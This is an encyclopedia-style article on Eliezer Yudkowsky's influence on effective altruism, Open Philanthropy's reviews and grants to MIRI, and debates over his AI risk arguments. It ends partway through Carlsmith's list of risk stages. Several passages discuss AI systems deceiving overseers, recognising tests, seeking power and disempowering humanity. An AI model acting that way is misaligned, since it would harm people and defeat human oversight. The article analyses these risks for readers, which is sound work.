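# Eliezer Yudkowsky and the effective altruism movement

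## How Yudkowsky's ideas reached the effective altruism movement

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher, best known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless people first learn how to make it safe. In 2000 he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. MIRI is concerned with the value alignment problem, which is how to give a very capable AI system goals that match human values. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Yudkowsky helped persuade its early members that AI should be one of their causes, and later became one of the movement's sharpest critics.

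Most of his readers found him online. From 2006 he wrote essays about clear thinking on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a community site on the same subject. Between 2010 and 2015 he also serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a long fan fiction in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. The people who gathered around this writing are usually called rationalists.

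People other than Yudkowsky founded the organisations at the centre of effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to work out which charities do the most with a donation. In 2011 they announced GiveWell Labs, for ideas that could not meet its usual standard of proof. GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder of AI safety work, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In Oxford, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 to encourage people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours followed in February 2011, and that December the people running the two groups chose the name Centre for Effective Altruism for their legal parent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also in Oxford, directed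 the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of machines cleverer than people.

Yudkowsky founded none of these groups. The case for his influence on them rests on his writing from before they existed, their leaders' later recollections, and surveys of their members.

### Early essays on charity

Some readers credit Yudkowsky with the movement's name. The claim goes back to *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), an essay whose moral begins "If you want to be an effective altruist". The essay opens with an experiment in which researchers asked three groups of people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups answered $80, $78 and $88. Yudkowsky considered two explanations, that people put a price on the mental picture of a single oil-soaked bird or that they pay just enough to feel they have done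 their duty. Under either explanation, the number of birds doesn't affect the amount. He told the reader to reason from the numbers as well as from the feeling about the bird.

The phrase is there, though the online copy cites a report dated 2010, so the text must have changed somewhat since 2007. Jeff Kaufman, an early member of the movement, noticed the sentence in July 2014 and added it to his 2012 post *A Name for a Movement?*. In that post he had listed eight rival labels and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving".

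The essay may not have been Oxford's source for the phrase, and it seems fair to credit the name to the Oxford groups. MacAskill's *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014) describes a rather haphazard process. The groups needed a name for their umbrella charity and for the kind of person who joined it; the working term was "super-hardcore do-gooder". In December 2011 they voted on a shortlist of fifteen names, including Rational Altruist Community and Big Visions Network. MacAskill lists seventeen voters, including Ord and himself but not Yudkowsky. One commenter objected that Ord and others had read LessWrong, so they might have picked up the phrase there. Yudkowsky replied that people reinvent phrases all the time, and that calling him its coiner "might be giving me too much credit". Another reader found an even earlier use, from January 2003, on the wiki of SL4, a mailing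 list that Yudkowsky had started.

The essays matter more for the attitude they taught. In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that donors usually want a warm feeling, the admiration of friends, and good done in the world, which he measured in imaginary units called utilons. A gift meant to provide all three will do each poorly, so he thought donors should buy them separately. Giving ten million dollars to a breast-cancer charity, for example, produces less warm feeling than turning one person's life around face to face, less talk at parties than funding a fashionable prize, and far less good than giving to the best charity available. His advice to a new billionaire was to give $10,000 anonymously to a struggling student for the warm feeling, give $100,000 to something stylish for the status, and then, "with absolute cold-blooded calculation", find the charity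 with the highest expected utilons per dollar. The billionaire should fund that charity until another dollar would do more good at the runner-up, and should spend at least twenty times as much on utilons as on the warm feeling.

The argument allows for imperfect altruism. Yudkowsky suspected that his own altruism would fade if he walked past small problems, so he did occasional good deeds to maintain it. Brian Tomasik, discussing the essay on a utilitarian forum that same month in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"* (2009), concluded that giving 95% to high-risk causes with high expected value and 5% to visible help is nearly as good as giving everything to the high-risk causes, and much easier to keep up. The argument still requires a common scale for comparing, say, a cured patient with a slightly safer century, and the essay assumes that donors can find one.

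Effective altruists still read the essay. By 2023 the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, had versions in Portuguese and Japanese. But the movement could not have learned to compare charities from the essay, because GiveWell had been comparing them by results since 2007, and the philosopher Peter Singer had been arguing since the 1970s that people have a duty to give. Charity was also a side topic for Yudkowsky's readers at first. Karnofsky remembers the blogs as mostly about rationality, with articles on effective giving rare on LessWrong until 2010.

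### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's own account is the best testimony available, partly because the events it describes led to so much funding. He gave it in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, he met several people from Yudkowsky's circle, who introduced him to the idea that advanced AI might be dangerous and to Yudkowsky's views in particular. He found the subject fascinating. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would be "friendly", Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose aims match human values.

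He did nothing about it, mainly because he felt unqualified to judge the argument and saw almost no qualified people endorsing MIRI. He reasoned that if so few computer scientists supported an idea this important, they presumably had strong objections that they had not bothered to write down. MIRI's staff added to his doubts by seeming to think that they might build human-level AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

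By 2011 Karnofsky thought he had found the missing objection: future AI systems might be tools, which work out an answer and leave a person to act on it. MIRI assumed they would be agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. No MIRI supporter he spoke to could explain to his satisfaction why agents were more likely, and friends in technical fields found the tool idea natural. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI that included this objection and his other doubts.

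Over the next three years, he changed his mind about what the experts' silence meant. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing MIRI's questions, but were uninterested in them or feared looking unserious. GiveWell's staff began a short investigation in January 2014, and by June he had published his guess that the field's inactivity did not reflect justified confidence.

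Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, but "more clearly and carefully stated". He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, publicly agreed that there was a value alignment problem. The critics Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher use the tool argument. Friends in the field also told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues were very unlikely to have an unstated rebuttal. Reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 settled the question for him. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI.

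He says MIRI played a smaller part in the change. It had become better run since 2012, and talking to its staff cleared up a misunderstanding about "Pascal's Mugging", a term MIRI had introduced for the trick of using a tiny chance of a vast payoff to demand action now. Many MIRI supporters had seemed to him to argue this way, but the staff expected to defend probabilities of 1% or 10%. Separately, as he learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, he came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools, which was closer to MIRI's position in their earlier dispute.

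Karnofsky wrote his 2016 account nine years after the first event it describes, but it can be checked against an earlier post. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that MIRI was not a strong opportunity for a donor. These views match the later account well, but his reasons match less closely. In the discussion under the post, he doesn't mention missing endorsements, the consideration he ranked first in 2016. He complains instead that the arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts were, and that he could not put MIRI's chance of success above any threshold at all. The two accounts don't contradict each other, since the later one mentions that the mugging problem once seemed to him the main disagreement, but hindsight may have changed how he ranked his reasons.

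On this evidence, Karnofsky got the argument from Yudkowsky but did not act on it for seven years, and Bostrom's book provided the test that the argument passed. Open Philanthropy divided credit in a similar way in 2016, when it acknowledged MIRI's early work on value alignment.

### What members told the surveys

Evidence about ordinary members comes from the EA Survey, which volunteers and later the research organisation Rethink Priorities have run since 2014. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* had 2,408 participants, and the organisers based their full analysis on the 813 who counted themselves members and had answered enough questions. LessWrong was the most common place to have first heard of effective altruism, at 39.1%, ahead of friends and Giving What We Can. About 44% named the site as important in getting them involved.

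That figure is high for one website and probably unreliable, because there is no list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample. The 2014 organisers themselves warned that some groups might be over-represented. In the 2024 survey, the blog Astral Codex Ten's share as a first source fell from 8.4% to 4.6% when analysts excluded people who had reached the questionnaire through that blog. If LessWrong readers were similarly keen to fill in the 2014 survey, the true share was well below 39.1%.

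The decline since then has been steep. In 2019, 2,137 people told Rethink Priorities how they had first heard of the movement, and 9.6% named LessWrong, level with 80,000 Hours and behind personal contacts at 14%. LessWrong's share was still shrinking in *EA Survey 2022*, which had over 3,500 respondents. In the latest survey, from 2024, 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, or 6 or 7% of the 2,078 respondents overall. Personal contacts accounted for 17.9% and 80,000 Hours for 15.8%. LessWrong's smaller share need not mean it brought in fewer people, since other routes were growing. Roughly a fifth of respondents in 2024 still said LessWrong had helped to get them involved.

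The people who found effective altruism through Yudkowsky's fiction are harder to count. In 2022, HPMOR was the book people mentioned most after Singer's books and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, though it was a long way behind them. In 2024, five of the 111 people who named a book (4.5%) named HPMOR. The real number is higher, because many who arrived through HPMOR ticked LessWrong. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made his name on LessWrong, so Yudkowsky also indirectly brought in some of the people who came through that blog. But LessWrong has hundreds of writers, and a reader who found effective altruism there may have found it in someone else's post.

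Open Philanthropy's staff ran a narrower survey in late 2020. They invited people whose careers they thought especially promising, most of them longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future), and received up to 217 answers per question. Eli Rose, who reported the results in *Introduction & Takeaways*, found that the works of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Singer were among the influences respondents rated highest, alongside organisations such as 80,000 Hours. LessWrong came in a second tier. Rose chose not to publish a ranking, so outsiders cannot tell whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom came first. Respondents also reported bad experiences with rationalist groups and writings more often than with others. Such experiences were probably undercounted, because anyone whom the rationalists had driven away altogether was unlikely to be invited.

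### Bostrom, Shulman, Ord and the missing comparison

Yudkowsky's influence is hard to separate from that of people who were making related arguments at the same time. Even when Karnofsky first encountered these ideas, they came from at least two sources. Michael Vassar, later MIRI's president, and Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked at both MIRI and Bostrom's institute, pointed him to an essay by Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* argues that the future could hold so many lives that reducing the risk of extinction outweighs nearly any other good deed. The reason for caring so much about extinction was therefore Bostrom's, while the account of how AI might cause it was presented to Karnofsky chiefly as Yudkowsky's. Karnofsky also singles out Shulman's reasoning as broadly informed and as critical of its sources as GiveWell's, and says it helped raise his opinion of the whole community.

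Ord's contribution is easier to separate, at least in the early years. Giving What We Can grew out of concern about global poverty, and it brought in people who had no prior interest in AI. In one round of the EA Survey, people who had first come from LessWrong made up 26% of those who favoured AI and other long-term causes, compared with 12% of the whole sample. LessWrong may have convinced those people about AI, or it may have attracted people already inclined to worry about it.

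This evidence cannot show what effective altruism would have done without Yudkowsky. People can report which source they found first, but they do not know which they would have found otherwise. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy found that 13 of 217 respondents had come across two sources independently, often rationalist writing and effective altruism, or Bostrom and effective altruism. Rose thought the real figure was much higher, since nobody had asked about it directly. For these people, removing Yudkowsky might have changed little. Rose also noted that almost anyone could be the friend who recommends HPMOR, whereas the book itself has no obvious substitute.

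The larger unknowns concern the years before there were any members to survey. Without MIRI, Bostrom might have written much the same book, written it later, or written a different one. Without Yudkowsky's essays, Vassar and Shulman might have had nothing to tell Karnofsky about AI in 2007. The later record is a little more informative. According to *EA Survey 2020*, AI risk had risen in members' priorities since 2015 while global poverty had fallen, and over roughly the same years LessWrong's share of newcomers fell. Some of the rise in concern about AI may reflect who joined and who left. But by then 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy and Bostrom's readers were all spreading that concern, and a newcomer could take up the cause without having read Yudkowsky.

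## How effective altruist funders and writers judged MIRI and his views

Some people who took up Yudkowsky's cause thought MIRI was a poor organisation to pursue it. Readers had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate MIRI, and in May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend it. He also thought that, given MIRI's finances at the time, withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating.

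### Karnofsky's critique and the replies

MIRI wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, and possibly to build one itself. Karnofsky imagined that MIRI had built a machine far cleverer than any human, with a formal argument that its goals were safe, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He still thought there was a more than 90% chance that switching it on would cause a catastrophe, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

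He thought that a tool would be much safer. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool and an agent could use the same calculation to find the action that would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. They would differ only in the last step, where the programmer chooses whether the software displays the action or carries it out. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to work that way by default. People could then use the tool to help design a safe agent, which would make any theory MIRI had developed beforehand redundant.

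*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), by Yudkowsky, answered that the instruction to display a plan hides most of the difficulty. A program working on a hard problem cannot score every possible action, so its suggestions depend on how it searches, and people often can't check them. If a chess program recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search through billions of positions. The designers might therefore reward the program for answers that people understand and that turn out to be accurate. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a commenter's example, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that the patient will respond to a fatal prognosis by suicide, so it replies that death is certain. The patient's suicide then makes the answer accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

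Yudkowsky argued that building a tool AI would take much the same specialists as building an agent. He also rejected the charge that MIRI had neglected tool AI as an obvious solution. Pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not proposed it, he said, and plenty of software acts without consulting anyone. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders faster than a person could approve them.

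This reply seriously weakens the idea that tools are safe by default, but it does less to show that people will build agents. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, made that argument in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He argued that agents are powerful, so even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had anticipated this. He doubted that a programmer reckless enough to launch an agent would stop to apply MIRI's theory, and thought the remedy was security measures to prevent the launch. MIRI has since come to a similar view. It began moving from research to communications and policy work in 2023, and now campaigns for governments to halt the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

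Neither man predicted the course of AI especially well. In a later EA Forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant judged both sides "fairly wrong", since AI had become surprisingly general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". That judgment is now out of date, because companies sell agents that work unsupervised for hours. This is roughly what one would expect from Muehlhauser's point about incentives, although people still use the same models as tools.

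Karnofsky's doubts about the organisation were better received. He complained that MIRI had few impressive endorsements and published little research, and that its staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational without having achieved much to show it. He also cited the theft of $118,803 in 2009, when MIRI's whole budget was $541,080. Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He wrote that MIRI's arguments were often vague, that its staff had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had at times been "pretty irrational" in running the organisation. He had since won court judgments against the two former employees who took the money, and had tightened financial controls. He said MIRI had published little research because it first had to find the donors and mathematicians to make it possible. He thought reforming MIRI would be easier than replacing it, because a new organisation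 would have to gather those people again.

MIRI's supporters often used Pascal's Mugging to argue for donating, but Karnofsky rejected the argument and noted that the institute's most prominent people, including Yudkowsky, did too. Muehlhauser held that the probability of a large impact "is not tiny". The two sides therefore disagreed about the size of that probability, which neither had a good way to measure.

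### Open Philanthropy's review in 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy had money to spend on it. Since 2013 MIRI's main programme had been agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should work. Few outsiders could judge the quality of this research, so Open Philanthropy organised something close to an experiment to assess it.

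MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to learn what an additional researcher would contribute. Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove. For example, a program might need to bet on a distant digit of pi before it has time to calculate it. The fifth was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

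Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei (the last two later went to Anthropic). Each of the four written papers went to two of them for review. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. The fifth result, on "logical induction", existed only as a presentation that MIRI wanted to keep confidential, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed it without outside help. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and why it might matter. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

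The advisors generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. (Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Internal and external reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was an exception, and its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisors thought the total output was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and that a supervised student would do substantially better.

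This is a harsh comparison for an institute that spent $1.65 million in 2015. But before the reviews, MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' disappointment is weak evidence about the research, because they would have reacted the same way to good work. However, a group doing poor work could make the same prediction. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to check the research, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI's staff and other researchers.

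The review had other limits. It covered only a sample of MIRI's work, and the reviewers had no comparable papers from another AI safety group to grade alongside it. Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these problems longest, also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that he might understand the work better.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year and expected to renew. Its staff said they could have justified any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million and chose the one that best signalled their attitude. They wanted to support an unusual line of research in case they had misjudged it, and to bring more technical people into a small field. They also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the value alignment problem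 and the time its senior staff had given to the review. But they feared that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

### The money after 2016

Open Philanthropy made its next grant sooner than planned, in October 2017, and it was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years. It attributed the change largely to one very positive review of the logical induction work, by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. In 2016, no outsider had reviewed that result, which MIRI said was better than its older work. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make such a grant because of one review alone. Most of its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical, but it thought there was now a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of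 turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made other AI grants by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

After that, the grants grew without a new public evaluation of the research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $2,652,500 over two years, including an amount added that November. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the staff saw the pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgements. The same committee decided the 2020 grant, and Open Philanthropy gave the same brief explanation for it.

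The funder and MIRI (2020) reported the 2020 grant as $7,703,750 over two years. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, it came to $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists only $6,243,750, because Open Philanthropy had arranged for Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, to provide the other $1.46 million. That partnership fell through, and other funders made up the difference.

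So between 2016 and 2020 MIRI's annual support from Open Philanthropy rose nearly ninefold, while the published opinion of its research improved only a little. The size of the grants is therefore a poor guide to what the funder thought of the work. (Yudkowsky has since claimed that Open Philanthropy's AI forecasts governed MIRI's funding.)

Open Philanthropy published no grants for MIRI's general support after 2020, but MIRI's records suggest it may have given more. An older version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Open Philanthropy with $14,758,050 in total, which is within $2,000 of the sum of the four grants above and a separate $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety. A newer version lists $15,925,143. The extra $1.17 million may be later support, although these totals also include matching funds that a donor's gift attracted.

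MIRI soon had less need of Open Philanthropy. In May 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave it tokens that it sold for $15.6 million, more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to it up to then. In *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), MIRI also thanked Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, whose lifetime donations to MIRI total $5.4 million. MIRI did not hold another fundraiser until December 2025.

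That fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, finances the fund and has given MIRI another $1.6 million directly. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

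The gift from Moskovitz makes it harder to say that MIRI and its old funder broke with each other. He and Cari Tuna are behind Good Ventures, which makes grants through Open Philanthropy, as *An update from Good Ventures* explains. But MIRI credits the $10 million to him personally, so it is not evidence that Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has changed its opinion of MIRI. The gift also did not fund the kind of research that the advisors reviewed in 2016, which MIRI had begun scaling back in late 2020.

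### Arguments about the warnings

A grant review can show whether experts consider a set of proofs correct, difficult and relevant to the funder's problem, but not whether Yudkowsky is right that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. MIRI's theorems could be excellent or mediocre whether or not that danger was real. Open Philanthropy considered AI risk an outstanding cause throughout the years in which it doubted MIRI's research. Evidence on Yudkowsky's warnings has to come from people who argued with them directly.

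Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) replied to *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, in which Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone or permanently end human control. Christiano agreed with much of the list, including the claim that AI systems might well disempower humanity deliberately and irreversibly. His general complaint was that Yudkowsky raised good considerations but drew far more confident conclusions than they could support.

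Christiano's most important objection was about learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky stresses that people must succeed on the first critical try, the first time they run a system that could kill them if they got it wrong. Christiano agreed, but accused him of wrongly inferring that people can learn nothing useful from experiments on weaker systems. He expected such systems to speed up research, including alignment research, well before any AI could defeat humanity.

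Yudkowsky had partly answered this in his list, where he argued that many of the worst problems will not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. Overseers cannot practice handling deception on a system that cannot yet deceive them, and a rapid gain in ability might break many safeguards at once. MIRI's staff now point to deception and cheating by current models as early confirmation of their warnings. That seems fair, but it also supports Christiano's case, since researchers are finding these failures in systems they can still study and correct. Nobody has yet tested how far the lessons will carry over to much stronger systems.

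The same argument resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They contend that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. MacAskill found the book disappointing. In his review, he said he thought it tacitly assumed a sudden jump in AI's abilities, without which people would have time to learn from earlier systems and use them in safety research. MIRI's defenders reply that no jump is necessary, because even with gradual progress there must be a first time that an AI could take over, and everything people learned before then would have come from AIs that could not. This reply supports the idea of a critical try but does not establish that people will fail it, which was Christiano's point three years earlier.

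Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in *More Was Possible* (2025) that Yudkowsky's conclusions had not changed when the technology did. In 2008 he was writing about programs that people would design by hand, and he doubted that neural networks had much potential, a mistake he has since admitted. The new book, which he co-wrote, is about neural networks instead. Yudkowsky became known for teaching people to change their minds, but Collier called him and his co-author "persistently unable to update their priors".

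MIRI replies that its argument never depended on the kind of program. On this view, an AI is dangerous if it combines great ability with goals that nobody has managed to specify, and any design powerful enough to be worth building could have both. Deep learning makes matters worse, MIRI argues, because engineers "grow" a neural network through training and don't understand it as well as a machine they had designed. This reply is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, in which he declined to back either neural networks or old-fashioned AI built from logical rules. But if the argument holds for every possible design, progress in understanding any particular design can do little to weaken it, and readers like Collier will wonder what evidence could count against it.

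Collier did offer some evidence, arguing that today's most capable systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking. Yudkowsky replies that predicting what people write differs from being like them, just as an actor can learn to play a drunk convincingly while staying sober. His reply shows that a system can write humanely without having humane goals, but not that training on human writing doesn't affect its goals. Even a partial effect would give the critics reason to doubt that disaster is nearly certain.

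MacAskill also called the book's analogy with evolution weak, as Christiano had before him. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants, yet humans invented contraception, so training an AI towards a goal does not reliably make it want that goal. MacAskill objected that evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can choose the training data, test a model in thousands of situations, and retrain it if they dislike the results. MIRI regards the analogy as an illustration of a general difficulty, and doubts that such tests would expose an AI clever enough to recognise them.

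MacAskill accused the book of treating misalignment and catastrophic misalignment as the same thing. An AI with somewhat wrong goals might not kill anyone, because it might care a little about people or prefer a safe bargain to a risky takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares consider several reasons why a superintelligence might spare humanity, such as trade or affection, and reject them all. They think it could nearly always find a use for the Earth's matter and energy that suited its goals better than keeping people alive and free. Their argument is strongest for an AI that is indifferent to people and much more powerful than humanity. For an AI that cares slightly about people or is unsure of winning, the argument relies on guesses about motives that neither side can yet check.

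## His case against Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Yudkowsky thinks effective altruists were too calm about AI, although Christiano, Collier and MacAskill all thought he was too sure of disaster. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong on 20 December 2025, he argued that Open Philanthropy and the movement's Oxford wing had misjudged AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He said they had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, later than they should have, and had put too low a probability on "AI ruin", the disaster he had described in *AGI Ruin*. He believed that these views had controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of views he considered saner.

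Yudkowsky had been saying this in private and felt guilty that nobody had had a chance to refute it. He therefore asked for evidence that people who expected AGI within 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT. He would also accept evidence that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Evidence that the funder had tolerated dissent, or that its mid-level staff had written EA Forum posts, would not be enough. He would also give no credit for public concessions such as a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared these to the concession of a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking steamship, who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within the week just as others begin to look for the lifeboats.

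He gave two examples of this thinking, a forecast by Ajeya Cotra and a risk estimate by Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy.

### Biological anchors

Cotra posted a draft report in September 2020 on when somebody would be able to afford to train a transformative AI. She used brains and evolution as guides to how much computation the training would take.

She first estimated the computation needed with the methods of 2020, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as a multiplication). Since she did not know which biological comparison was right, she used six "anchors" and gave each a weight.

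| Anchor | What training would require | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What a brain computes while growing up, with a large allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
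| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Everything that animal brains have computed since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough.

Next, Cotra estimated how these requirements would shrink as researchers found better methods. She assumed they would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until they reached a limit. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that amount to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy.

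Together these assumptions give the amount of computation that the biggest project could buy in any year. In 2035, for example, it would spend about $32 billion, and each dollar would buy about 64 times as much computation as in 2020. That comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the short-horizon requirement, which would by then have fallen to about 3 × 10²⁹. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the weighted share of her estimates of the required computation that the project could afford. It passes 50% around 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes that her aggressive assumptions gave a median of 2040 and her conservative ones 2090.

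Yudkowsky replied in December 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the needs of one are almost no guide to the needs of the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI by asking when computers will use 20 watts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison and expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010. They reached the speed he had in mind on schedule but did not become intelligent. Yudkowsky also expected AGI to come from methods not yet invented, and the computation it needed would depend on those methods. He saw no reason to think that anyone could predict that amount by assuming steady improvements to the methods of 2020.

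Scott Alexander was only partly persuaded. In his essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), he concluded that Cotra's report had changed his mind at least a little. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, took a similar view in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's 2025 post, where he called this kind of forecast the worst one "except all those other approaches". He defended it by saying that people had compared natural and human designs in a few cases where the answer was already known, and that the comparison "kinda sorta works", but he admitted that the written support for this was thin.

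Parts of Cotra's forecast have held up very well. She expected the largest training runs to cost $1 billion in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) expected far lower costs of $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander called Cotra's report "incredibly prescient" in many ways, because it had predicted the present boom and the importance of scale.

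Her median date has done less well. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) had already moved it from about 2050 to about 2040. Shah thinks the original date was too late mainly because it ignored how much AI would speed up progress before becoming transformative. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2025 discussion, still defends the original date. He pointed out that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year. His own median for that is around 2045.

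Yudkowsky was probably right that the forecast was too long, but the method could still be useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, had replaced the numbers he thought were wrong in Cotra's spreadsheet and arrived at a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that a method which yields 2030 or 2050 equally easily only gives people a formal justification for what they already believe. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to them. His experience suggests that the framework could help someone make a better forecast than Cotra's, but only if they used better numbers.

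### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the route to disaster by 2070 into six stages. He estimated the probability of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened:

1. People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation, at an affordable cost: 65%.
2. They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
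3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
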